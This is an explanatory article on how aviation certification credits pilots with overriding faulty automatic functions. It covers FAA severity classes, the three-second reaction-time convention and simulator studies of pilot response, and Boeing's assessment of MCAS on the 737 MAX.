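# Certifying automated control functions that count on a human to override them

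## How a safety assessment gives credit for a human response

Aircraft, power plants and cars contain automatic functions that operate controls without a command from the person in charge. Any such function can malfunction. A designer who wants approval for one can make the malfunction very rare, limit its effect so that nobody needs to react, or argue that a pilot, operator or driver will notice and correct it before anyone is harmed. A regulator who accepts that argument gives the design credit for the person's action. A human action that a safety assessment counts on in this way is called a credited human response.

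Civil aviation sets out in detail when a designer may count on a person to correct a machine. The best-known test of these criteria is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves part of the tail to push the nose down, was approved partly on assumptions about pilots that proved wrong in two fatal crashes. The human response enters an aviation assessment early, while engineers are still sorting hazards by judgement. It is hard to see afterwards, so this section follows the assessment from its start.

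### Type certification and the severity classes

An airline may not carry passengers in a new aircraft model until a regulator has approved its design under safety rules, a step called type certification. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants this approval. The rules for airliners are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and engineers cite them by section number, such as 25.1309 for equipment, systems and installations. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, must show compliance by analysis, testing or both. The FAA does not make every finding itself and, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, has handled the growing complexity of aircraft largely by delegating more of the work to the companies that build them.

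An advisory circular also describes acceptable ways to show compliance with 25.1309, though applicants may propose others. During the 737 MAX programme, the circular in force was the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), or AC 25.1309-1A.

A safety assessment starts from the effects of failures rather than from parts. For example, a function that moves a control surface may fail to act when needed, act when not needed, or move the surface too far. Each of these, together with its effect on the aircraft and the people inside, is a failure condition. In the functional hazard assessment, the applicant's engineers list the failure conditions and use engineering and operational judgement to give each one a severity class. They address probabilities later, and the severity class determines how low those must be.

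| Severity class | Effect | How rare it must be | Usual ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; crew actions well within their capabilities | May be probable | No firm ceiling (10⁻³ as a rough guide) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; a crew too burdened to perform its tasks reliably; serious or fatal injury to very few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
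| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The descriptions in the table follow the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed rule change. The 1988 circular had three classes (minor, major and catastrophic), but it split "major" into two grades, the more severe of which is roughly what engineers now call hazardous. It also called every probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ "improbable", and advised applicants to agree early with the FAA on a figure for each major condition. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX already used the four class names.

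These ceilings are averages, and the FAA wrote "on the order of" because data on component failures are too rough for anything finer. The best known is the ceiling for catastrophic conditions, which the encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives as one in a billion flight hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a condition at the major ceiling would occur about 30 times a year, one at the hazardous ceiling about once in three years, and one at the catastrophic ceiling about once in 330 years.

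The severity definitions already take the crew's response into account. A failure condition is classed as minor partly because the pilots can handle it easily, and as hazardous partly because nobody can rely on them to handle it properly. An engineer therefore has to judge how well pilots will handle a failure condition in order to rank it.

### Fail-safe design and common causes

Under the fail-safe design concept, as the FAA set it out, a designer must assume that any single element, component or connection fails during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft must still be able to continue and land safely. The designer must also assume a second failure on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. This is why no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. An applicant cannot avoid this rule by citing a good service record. Even extensive experience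 without the failure, the FAA wrote, "can never be enough". The agency made a narrow exception for failure modes that any knowledgeable person would agree simply could not happen.

The circular lists eleven techniques for making a design fail-safe, including redundancy, isolation of systems from each other, failure warnings, and the procedures a flight crew follows after detecting a failure. Human action is therefore an ordinary part of fail-safe design. The FAA added that designers usually need to combine two or more of these techniques.

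Two redundant sensors protect an aircraft only to the extent that they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards that the designer had assumed were independent. The FAA's examples include loss of power, fluid contamination, localized fire, faulty parts and human error. The FAA's 2022 proposal defines a single failure to include any set of occurrences that the applicant cannot show to be independent. Under that definition, if the same icing or calibration mistake can upset both sensors, their failures count as one.

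### What the rules asked of flight controls

Three sections mattered most for an automatic function that moves a control surface on the 737 MAX. (The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has since amended two of them, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has replaced the 1988 circular.)

Section 25.1309 applied to systems in general. Catastrophic failure conditions had to be extremely improbable, and major ones improbable. The applicant also had to provide warnings that alerted the crew to unsafe conditions and let them take corrective action. The design of the controls and warnings had to minimize crew errors that could create further hazards.

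Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics supervisor, reprinted section 25.671, the rule on flight control systems, on his website Satcom Guru in 2019. Under 25.671(c), the aircraft had to be capable of continued safe flight and landing after any single flight control failure other than a jam, and after any combination of failures not shown to be extremely improbable, "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". Jams had a separate test. Probable malfunctions could have only minor effects, and the pilot had to be able to counteract them readily. In 2024 the FAA described the requirements on single and combined failures as functionally equivalent to the catastrophic-failure requirement in 25.1309, though applicants may use different methods to show compliance with each.

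Section 25.672 was narrower. It applied when an aircraft needed stability augmentation (automatic functions that improve how it handles) or another automatic or power-operated system to meet the rules on flight characteristics. The applicant had to provide a clear warning of any failure that could become unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The aircraft had to remain safely controllable after any single failure of the system. The design also had to permit "initial counteraction" of failures, again without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or by "overriding the failure by movement of the flight controls in the normal sense". The "normal sense" is the usual direction, such as pulling back on the column to raise the nose.

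The word "initial" deserves attention. A pilot who pulls back has counteracted the failure for the moment, but still has to work out what went wrong and choose the right procedure, possibly while holding a heavy column. The FAA's flight test guide dealt with the heavy column by assumption. As the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) quotes it, the guide assumed that a pilot would at once reduce such forces by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions, so that they would not last for any significant time. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

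### What an applicant could assume about the crew

In its 1988 circular, the FAA told applicants to consider the warning the crew would receive and the complexity of the action they would have to take. An applicant could take credit for a correct response if the crew could alleviate or overcome the failure condition in the time available, without jeopardizing other safety-related tasks and without exceptional skill or strength. This credit applied to both qualitative and quantitative assessments. The approved flight manual had to describe the action unless it counted as normal airmanship, roughly what any competent pilot does without a checklist.

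The applicant did not have to estimate how often crews would fail to perform the task. The FAA considered numerical assessments of crew error "not feasible" in practice, and concluded that an applicant can take full credit for a reasonable task. Engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a bad outcome down to the combinations of events that would produce it, and multiply the probabilities of the events in each combination. Full credit amounts to entering a probability of zero that the crew fails.

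A qualitative test had some merit in 1988, when nobody had good data on how often airline crews mishandle a particular malfunction. An invented figure such as one in a thousand would have looked scientific but been easy to adjust until the design passed. A qualitative test at least makes people argue about warnings and workload. But if the crew's response passes the test, the assessment in effect sets the probability of crew error to zero, the most favourable value possible. A joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found in 2002 that no methods existed to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". By 2019 the NTSB thought more rigorous, validated methods had probably become available, but it was concerned that they were still neither common nor required.

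The FAA attached conditions to the credit. The design had to minimize the potential for hazardous crew errors. A warning had to be "timely, rousing, obvious, clear, and unambiguous" and come while the aircraft and the crew could still do something about the failure. The FAA accepted natural warnings, which are inherent in the failure, as well as lights and horns, so an applicant could argue that a pilot would feel the nose drop. Human checks could not replace a practical and reliable automatic monitor for significant hidden failures. The FAA gave such checks no value against a catastrophic failure that occurs suddenly and without any indication.

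On the last page of the circular, the FAA asked the applicant to record the basis for each classification, which might be an analysis or a ground, flight or simulator test. It also wanted support for any assumptions, a list of the required crew actions, and a description of the precautions against common-cause failures. These demands are sensible but loose. The circular gives no response time in seconds and does not call for a trial with a representative sample of airline pilots. The applicant and the certification office largely decided between themselves how much proof an assumption about pilots needed.

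### From an assumed response to a lower class

Credit for a human response matters most when the engineers rank the severity of the failure condition. The FAA told them to take account of any "required or likely crew action" at that point, along with other factors that make a failure more or less severe. Suppose an automatic function pushes the nose down by mistake at low altitude. If nobody reacts, the aircraft hits the ground and the condition is catastrophic. If the pilots promptly correct the same fault in the same hardware, they have a stressful minute with a heavier workload, and the condition is major.

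Reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major raises its permitted frequency from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a factor of 10,000. It also removes the bar on single failures, which applies only when the outcome is catastrophic. One sensor may then be enough if it is sufficiently reliable.

A less severe classification also reduces the analysis required. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA asked for a very thorough safety assessment, usually combining qualitative and quantitative analysis. For a major condition, an appraisal of the design and its installation, together with satisfactory service experience of similar systems, was often enough, and the circular's flowchart calls for only a qualitative assessment of ordinary major conditions. The NTSB notes more generally that the requirements for equipment design, crew procedures and training depend on the classification.

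This is reasonable if the judgement about the crew is right, but later steps are unlikely to test that judgement. Engineers who receive a condition already labelled "major" will calculate how often the sensor fails. They have no particular reason to draw a branch for a crew that does not respond, and if they drew one, they could still give the crew's response full credit under the circular.

### An invented example

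In this made-up example, a function relies on one sensor that develops a fault once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Every such fault makes the function push the nose down. If crews always cope, the failure condition is classified as major, the maximum allowed rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and one sensor just meets the limit.

Now suppose that 1 crew in 100 fails to cope and the aircraft crashes. The rate of crashes is

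10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour,

which is 100 times the catastrophic ceiling. To get down to 10⁻⁹ with one sensor, no more than 1 crew in 10,000 could fail. No ordinary simulator session with a handful of test pilots can establish a figure like that. Ten pilots out of ten succeeding is just what one would expect if 1 in 100 fails, and quite likely even if 1 in 20 does.

The designer can instead fit two sensors and disable the function whenever they disagree. A false push on the nose now needs both sensors to go wrong together. If their faults are independent, and one allows a full hour for the two faults to coincide, the rate is about

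10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

That is below the limit for catastrophic failures even with no help from the crew. However, either sensor can now switch the function off, so it will be unavailable about twice as often as before, and the designer has to show that the aircraft is safe without it. For most functions that add to an aircraft's stability, this is much the easier thing to show, and 25.672 already required the aircraft to be controllable after a single failure.

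The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose 1% of sensor faults have a cause that affects both sensors in the same way. The two readings then agree, the comparison finds nothing wrong, and the function acts on false data at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a thousand times the 10⁻¹⁰ rate from independent faults, which now hardly matters. If crews still save 99 aircraft in 100, crashes occur at about 10⁻⁹ per hour, right at the ceiling. The two-sensor design therefore still depends on the crew, but it can meet the ceiling with a much less reliable crew than the single-sensor design could.

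The example still assumes, too optimistically, that crews fail 1 time in 100 whatever caused the malfunction. A sensor fault that causes the malfunction may also confuse the crew by setting off false warnings elsewhere in the cockpit. The human safeguard is therefore open to common-cause failure, just as a second sensor is. The relevant figure is how often crews fail when they face this fault along with everything else it triggers. The NTSB warned that if manufacturers assume a correct response without examining all the alerts that may accompany a failure, both the hazard classification and the resulting design may be wrong.

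### Stabilizer trim and the angle-of-attack sensor

The history of MCAS on the 737 involves the horizontal stabilizer, which is the small wing at the tail, and the elevator, which is the hinged surface along the stabilizer's rear edge. Pilots pull or push the control column to move the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose from moment to moment. To trim the aircraft, they tilt the whole stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its attitude without steady force on the column. If the stabilizer moves too far in the nose-down direction, the pilot has to keep pulling to stay level.

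An electric motor drives the stabilizer. Pilots command the motor with switches on their control wheels, and automatic functions can command it too. A large trim wheel beside the pilots turns as the stabilizer moves. Two cutout switches disconnect the motor from electric and autopilot commands, and the crew can then trim by hand. According to the NTSB's summary, Boeing's procedure for a runaway stabilizer is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set both switches to cutout, and trim manually.

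The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the aircraft. When it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. An angle-of-attack sensor measures it with a small vane that turns with the airflow. A faulty sensor can keep producing angles that are wrong. This happened on a Boeing 747 in 2006 after a badly tightened screw let a gear slip on the vane's shaft, according to a British investigation that Ron Belt, a reader, summarized in a comment on Satcom Guru. The stall warning operated as the aircraft took off. The replacement sensor developed an unrelated fault about ten days later.

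On the 737, angle-of-attack readings feed the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and computers also use them to correct the displayed airspeed and altitude. One bad sensor can therefore cause a false stall warning and make the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree. The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS as first delivered relied on only one at a time.

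## Pilot reaction times assumed and measured in autopilot tests

The FAA's 1988 circular let an applicant count on the crew to act without stating how quickly they would do so. For autopilots, the agency has long used reaction times in seconds. An autopilot moves the flight controls through small motors called servos, and a servo that runs to its limit can roll an aircraft steeply in a few seconds. Testers have to decide how long to wait after such a fault before starting the recovery, and this delay represents the pilot's reaction time.

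### The three-second convention

Beringer and Harris (1997), of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute, described the convention for light aircraft in *Automation in General Aviation*. Certification practice allowed a pilot one second to detect an obvious fault and three more to diagnose it and begin the recovery, four seconds in all. Within that time, the fault was not allowed to bank the aircraft more than 60 degrees or load the airframe outside a range of zero to two times gravity. After a fault in pitch or trim, the aircraft also had to stay within its speed limits, not stall, and be recoverable without excessive force. On a coupled approach, where the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway, the three seconds were reduced to one because the FAA believed pilots watch their instruments more closely there.

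The delay allowed for the pilot's response limits the autopilot's design. If an aircraft rolls at a constant rate, a four-second delay and a 60-degree roll limit permit 15 degrees per second. That is about how fast a failed roll servo could roll an aircraft of the class that Beringer and Harris studied. A seven-second delay would cut the permitted rate to about 8.6 degrees per second, and a nine-second delay to 6.7. To meet those lower limits, a designer would need a slower or weaker servo, or a device that disconnected it automatically.

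Nobody seems to know for certain where the three-second and one-second delays came from. Beringer and Harris quote a 1983 law journal article on autopilot litigation in which J. E. Cooling and P. V. Herbers wrote that there were "no studies available to support" either delay. The FAA's office for small aircraft later suggested to Beringer and Harris that the data came from a 1960s study of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Even if that is right, a study of professional crews is weak support for a rule about private pilots, who often fly alone.

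The three seconds also start only when the pilot notices the fault. FAA flight test staff told Beringer and Harris about malfunctions that the pilot missed until someone else pointed them out, sometimes after the aircraft had exceeded the limits on bank, speed or load. Those autopilots failed certification, so the limits gave some protection against subtle faults, for which a fixed reaction time means little.

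### Two simulator studies of light-aircraft pilots

Beringer and Harris set out to compare the convention with what ordinary pilots do. They recruited 29 pilots for one study and 24 for another, and some took part in both. All had experience with autopilots and held instrument ratings, which qualify a pilot to fly in cloud. The simulator represented a Piper Malibu, a single-engine light aircraft. The researchers told the pilots that the research was about routine autopilot use and asked them to keep the autopilot engaged as much as possible. Each pilot then experienced four malfunctions during a flight of just over an hour.

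The table gives the response times for five of the faults. In the commanded roll, the autopilot rolled the aircraft past its target bank angle at 6 degrees per second. The runaway roll servo rolled it faster, at 12 to 15 degrees per second. In the trim runaway, a motor drove a small tab on the elevator towards its limit, with much the same effect as a runaway stabilizer on a 737. The attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, failed by drifting slowly, and the autopilot followed the false reading into a turn.

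| Malfunction | Action timed | Median | Mean | Spread | Against the four-second allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded roll | Autopilot disconnected | 8.5 s | 16.5 s | 1.8 to 107.1 s | More than half slower |
| Runaway trim, nose up | First action | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 0.2 to 39.2 s | More than half slower; all but one of 25 took over 3 s |
| Runaway trim, nose down | First action | 6.1 s | 12.2 s | 90% within 15 s | More than half slower |
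| Runaway roll servo | Autopilot disconnected | 3.1 s | 7.3 s | 1.5 to 42.8 s | More than half within it; about a fifth took 5 s or more |
| Failed attitude indicator | First diagnosis | 34.8 s | 48.8 s | 12.7 to 263 s | All slower |

The convention fits the runaway roll servo fairly well, because the fault was sudden and hard to miss and pilots only had to press a button to fix it. The mean disconnect time is still more than twice the median, because a few pilots left the autopilot connected for a long time. Most of them were at least countering the roll. Every pilot responded in some way within five seconds, often by turning the control wheel against the roll.

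### Fighting the autopilot

When the autopilot commanded too much roll, 18 of the 29 pilots disconnected it as their first action. They took 5.9 seconds on average, and the slowest took 11.8. Another ten first overpowered the servo by hand or used a mode that let them steer without disconnecting, and took 26 seconds on average to disconnect. Beringer and Harris called these responses "manual override", though in the usual sense disconnecting an autopilot also overrides it. With a slow drift in pitch, more than half the pilots flew against the autopilot, and three never identified the fault.

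Overpowering an autopilot can make matters worse. In many designs the autopilot responds to a sustained push or pull by trimming the aircraft the other way, so the pilot must apply more and more force. Beringer and Harris describe how this happened on a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The captain pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up, until the aircraft stalled at a pitch of about 52 degrees. In another accident, the pilot of a Beech Bonanza reported that he could not switch his autopilot off, and crashed 45 minutes later near Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Investigators found the trim fully nose-down, so holding the aircraft level would have taken about 45 pounds of force.

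The data do not support inexperience as an explanation for this. Beringer and Harris found no systematic link between total flying hours and the choice of strategy. When a roll sensor failed, the pilots who flew against the autopilot reported nearly twice as much recent instruction and instrument practice as those who disconnected it at once. Over half of this group flew as part of their job, and the group included four of the five FAA pilots in the sample. Some organizations preferred their pilots to "work with" an autopilot that had a mild fault. Owners also had a financial reason to do this, because a description of the odd behaviour could save a technician time and lower the repair bill.

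Pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster to three of the four malfunctions in the first study.

### When a late response matters

Late responses in the first study did little harm. One pilot exceeded 60 degrees of bank in one recovery, and all other recoveries stayed within the attitude and speed limits. A defender of the convention could fairly say that the pilots reacted more slowly than the FAA assumed, but the aircraft tolerated the delay.

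In the second study's nose-down trim runaway, by contrast, 13 of the 24 pilots ended in overspeed or in a steep descent within 100 feet of the ground, at which point the researchers froze the simulator. Their first actions were not unusually slow compared with those for the other faults. But the autopilot's elevator servo at first held the nose up against the trim, which hid the problem. When the servo could no longer do so, the nose dropped quickly. In one typical unsuccessful run, the nose was 18 degrees below the horizon after 6.7 seconds, close to the median time for a first action, and it later passed 30 degrees.

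The pilots' first action did not cure the fault. They could interrupt the trim motor by holding down a switch, but had to pull a circuit breaker to stop it permanently. Half of them took more than 16 seconds to pull the breaker, and one took 160. Seven of the failures came with a warning tone and six without it. The tone made no visible difference, though the groups were too small for a statistical test. In the first study, two pilots had not heard the tone, possibly because of high-frequency hearing loss.

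The researchers modelled their autopilot on a real one that disconnects itself when the trim runs away. They removed that protection to represent other models that lack it, so the result of 13 out of 24 does not predict what would happen in the Malibu. It is better evidence of how much the automatic disconnect helps. The simulator also did not move, and a pilot in a real aircraft might feel a sudden roll sooner. On the other hand, pilots who had just dealt with one malfunction in a supposedly routine flight had reason to expect another, which probably made their later responses faster than they would be on an ordinary day.

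After the first study, Beringer and Harris recommended a longer delay for excessive commanded rolls and lost sensor data, enough to cover at least 75% of the general pilot population. They also suggested that the FAA consider dropping the shorter delay on approach, because pilots there had responded no faster to the trim runaway than pilots in a climb. With only 25 pilots split between the two conditions, they could easily have missed a real difference of a second or two. Their final position was milder. They thought the existing guidelines were adequate for failures with strong accelerations and a simple remedy, but asked for longer delays for subtle failures. They also wanted regular training in autopilot failures and wider use of devices that detect a fault, disconnect the autopilot and inform the pilot.

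### Are airline crews faster?

The FAA has used the same delays for airliners: three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second on approach and just after takeoff. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) quotes them from the agency's 2018 flight test guide. Airline crews have two pilots and regular simulator checks, so they might do better than the volunteers in Oklahoma.

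In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed what the FAA could use to judge assumptions about response times. Like Chandra and colleagues, they work at the Volpe Center, the US Department of Transportation's research centre. They cite a series of simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took two to three seconds to notice an urgent message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it. The researchers in those studies concluded that a pilot needs eight to eleven seconds to respond to an alert that demands immediate action.

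Pilots can react much faster when they know what is coming. Collision-avoidance equipment tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. In an early simulator study, pilots responded to these commands in one to seven seconds. A later prototype warned them of the other aircraft 40 seconds before the command, and after several commands in the same session they responded in less than two seconds. Three seconds is therefore realistic for a rehearsed action after a clear cue, but it may be too short for a fault that the pilot has never met and must first identify.

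Surprise slows pilots' responses. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study of emergency training by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, the team gave 18 pilots a stall, a low-level wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well when the event came as a surprise. Cardosi and colleagues describe a French study in which the autopilot caused the surprise. The pilots had orders to speed up and descend, but the autopilot levelled off to keep the speed within limits. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out what was happening and slowed down, after 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue that pointed out the conflict, all the pilots responded correctly.

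Certification tests flown by test pilots can easily underestimate how long airline pilots take to react. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) reports a study by Chinese researchers in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article, the study involved 16 pilots and three abnormal scenarios in an Airbus A320 simulator. With so few pilots, the ratio could be well off, but test pilots would be expected to react faster because they spend their careers looking for trouble in unfamiliar aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues cite research showing that experts and novices use different strategies to diagnose problems, and conclude that professional test pilots are poor predictors of how representative pilots will behave.

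Pilots can react quickly but still respond wrongly or too weakly. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1986 study of warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots reacted within about five seconds, but then pulled up too slowly and too gently to survive many of the encounters. They also describe a 2005 experiment in which airline pilots, 16 of whom flew the Boeing 737, sat in front of a poster of a flight deck and talked through five failures, including a runaway stabilizer. The pilots had no warning that this was a memory test, and they had trouble naming the cause and choosing the right procedure, even though the setting was not stressful.

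Reports from airline service also suggest that crews can find diagnosis difficult. Chandra and colleagues analysed 20 incidents that crews had reported to a confidential NASA database. In about half, the crew had difficulty working out what was wrong, sometimes because indications conflicted or came and went. The team also reviewed five accidents, including the two 737 MAX crashes. They did not measure response times, and 20 detailed, self-reported accounts cannot show how common the difficulty is. But the accounts do suggest that the time to the first action covers only part of what a crew has to do.

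The FAA has also funded broader research. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature and judged that it would not support a formal meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They argue that as automation grows, an aircraft can get into more states than any set of "if this, then that" checklists can cover, and they focus mainly on training crews to adapt. A companion report, *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022), explains how to run simulator trials of unexpected events, including how to choose scenarios and measure performance. An applicant would need a method of this kind to replace an assumed reaction time with a measured one.

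### Which pilots should the standard cover?

Some pilots will take longer to react than any fixed delay allows. Beringer and Harris proposed a delay that covers at least 75% of pilots, but they did not derive that figure from a safety target. Whether 75% is enough depends on how often the fault occurs and what happens to the slower pilots.

Take the worst case, in which every pilot who misses the deadline crashes. If the fault occurs λ times per flight hour and a fraction q of pilots is too slow, the crash rate is λ × q. To meet the airliner ceiling of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions, λ can be at most

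10⁻⁹ / q per flight hour.

With 75% of pilots covered, q is 0.25 and the fault may occur at most 4 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Relying on the pilot therefore raises the allowed fault rate by a factor of only four, compared with 100 when 99% are covered. With full credit for the crew, q is zero and the formula sets no limit on the fault rate.

The worst case is far too pessimistic for many faults. In the first study, the commanded roll did almost no damage even when pilots took half a minute to react, so a 75% standard may be adequate for a fault like that. The nose-down trim runaway comes much closer to the worst case. A sensible standard would therefore set the percentile by how quickly the fault becomes unrecoverable, rather than use one delay for every fault.

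A higher percentile also takes more evidence. If every pilot in a trial responds in time, 11 pilots are enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 75% of the population would do so. Showing the same for 95% of the population takes 59 pilots, and for 99%, 299. Those figures assume a random sample of the people who will fly the aircraft and a trial that surprises them.

Lengthening the assumed delay eventually stops helping. For the commanded roll, Beringer and Harris calculated that nine seconds would accommodate 90% of their sample, but that figure fits only the pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once. Among those who fought it, reaching 90% took about 48 seconds. To stay within 60 degrees of bank for that long, an autopilot could roll at little more than one degree per second, a limit no designer would accept. For this group, a designer would do better to add an automatic disconnect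 or an alert that identifies the button to press.

### The state of FAA guidance

In February 2024, Cardosi and colleagues still listed assessing applicants' assumptions about response times and error rates as a research gap. Manufacturers sometimes measure both while developing new systems, but they treat the results as proprietary and rarely publish them. At the time, the FAA was compiling and reviewing more data on pilot performance. Cardosi and colleagues cautioned that results from one group of pilots may not apply to another, and that performance in a simulator is a best case. They also thought experts would always have to interpret a response time for the particular task, which makes a new universal figure unlikely to be much use.

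The FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot response times by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the agency has done so or what figures the guidance contains.

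## How Boeing and the FAA assessed MCAS, 2012 to 2017

In June 2012 Boeing applied to the FAA for approval of the 737 MAX as a new version of the existing 737, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. During those years Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a major failure condition, because it expected pilots to notice the stabilizer moving and correct it. Critics are broadly right that this class allowed Boeing to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor, though a higher class might not by itself have forced Boeing to use a second.

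### Why the new engines led to MCAS

The MAX burns less fuel than its predecessor, the 737 NG, partly because of its new engines, which have a larger fan and a redesigned housing, or nacelle. According to the NTSB, Boeing found during preliminary design that the engines and nacelles tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack and mid-range Mach numbers (speeds relative to the speed of sound). Those conditions can occur in a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. The control column should feel heavier as the pilot pulls harder. If the nose starts to rise on its own, the column feels lighter instead, and the pilot can easily pull too far.

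Boeing studied several remedies and chose MCAS along with some changes to the aircraft's shape. It built MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer automatically in manual flight when the airspeed changed. MCAS was a control layer, a function added to an existing system to correct its behaviour. The speed trim system had only one channel, but it had flown on 737s since 1984 without significant trouble, according to Peter Lemme of Satcom Guru.

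### How the original design worked

MCAS as first delivered worked in the following steps.

1. It could activate only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.
2. It activated when the angle of attack, as one sensor measured it, exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number.
3. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 degrees at high speed. The largest command took a little over nine seconds.
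4. When the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels.
6. If they used those switches and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and trimmed nose-down again.

In a real wind-up turn, the episode ends when the pilot relaxes the pull, the angle of attack drops, and the stabilizer returns to its earlier position. If a sensor is stuck at a high reading, the measured angle never drops, so the stabilizer does not return. The pilot's natural response was to trim against MCAS, but the FAA (2020) explained that releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, however briefly the pilot had pressed it. MCAS could then act again, and each new command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so successive commands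 could add up.

MCAS also bypassed an older safeguard. Boeing airliners since the 707 had switches at the base of the control column that stopped the stabilizer when the pilot pushed or pulled against its movement. Pulling back stopped a nose-down runaway, a protection called the aft column cutout. MCAS could not work with that protection in place, because it was meant to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Boeing therefore added a relay that disabled the aft column cutout while MCAS was operating. A second relay selected the faster trim speed, three times the autopilot's usual rate with flaps up.

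Lemme considered the loss of the cutout the decisive change. On earlier models, a pilot could raise the nose and stop the runaway just by pulling back on the column. On the MAX, the pilot also had to press the trim switch, or the stabilizer would keep moving until MCAS had finished its command.

### The 2016 extension to low speed

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed flight, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to use it at low Mach numbers as well, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall with the flaps up. The stabilizer is less effective at low speed and has to move further for the same result, so Boeing set the low-speed limit at 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. The high-speed limit stayed almost unchanged at 0.65 degrees.

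According to Lemme, Boeing also removed the requirement that the aircraft be pulling more than 1 g, as it does in a tight turn, before MCAS could act. A wings-level approach to a stall would not meet that requirement. Once Boeing removed it, a false sensor reading was enough to activate MCAS in an ordinary climb.

Boeing reconsidered the hazard class after the change and kept it at "major". Indonesian accident investigators recorded the reasoning in their final report, which Satcom Guru quotes. Boeing rated a full nose-down command at low speed as "minor". The worst case was still at high speed, where MCAS's authority had barely changed, so the earlier high-speed result still determined the hazard class. Boeing decided that a three-second malfunction at low speed needed no new simulation with pilots, because MCAS could not reach its limit in three seconds.

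It is unclear whether anyone tried the full low-speed command of 2.5 degrees in a simulator before approval. Boeing told the investigators that its pilots had evaluated it in the simulator, but elsewhere in the same report the investigators wrote that Boeing had simulated the function only to the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees. The NTSB accepted that pilots had re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the change, but did not say how far the stabilizer moved.

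Internal Boeing documents confirmed that the company had reassessed the hazards, but an appendix to the stabilizer safety analysis still gave the old limit of 0.6 degrees. Boeing told the FAA in July 2016 that it planned to extend MCAS to lower speeds, and told it specifically about the 2.5-degree limit that autumn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) questioned whether the consequences of this change were missed partly because of poor communication. The review team wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The team, which the FAA convened after the second crash, included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

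### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that it had used four assumptions in the simulator assessment of MCAS, and that it used the same four for flight controls on all its models. The NTSB found the assumptions, as a group, consistent with two certification rules and the FAA's flight test guide, AC 25-7C. The table matches each assumption to the passage with the closest wording.

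| Boeing's assumption | Closest FAA source | What the source provides |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal sense, without a specific procedure | Section 25.672 | The design must permit initial counteraction in this way or by switching the system off |
| Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength | Sections 25.671 and 25.672 | The design must not demand either |
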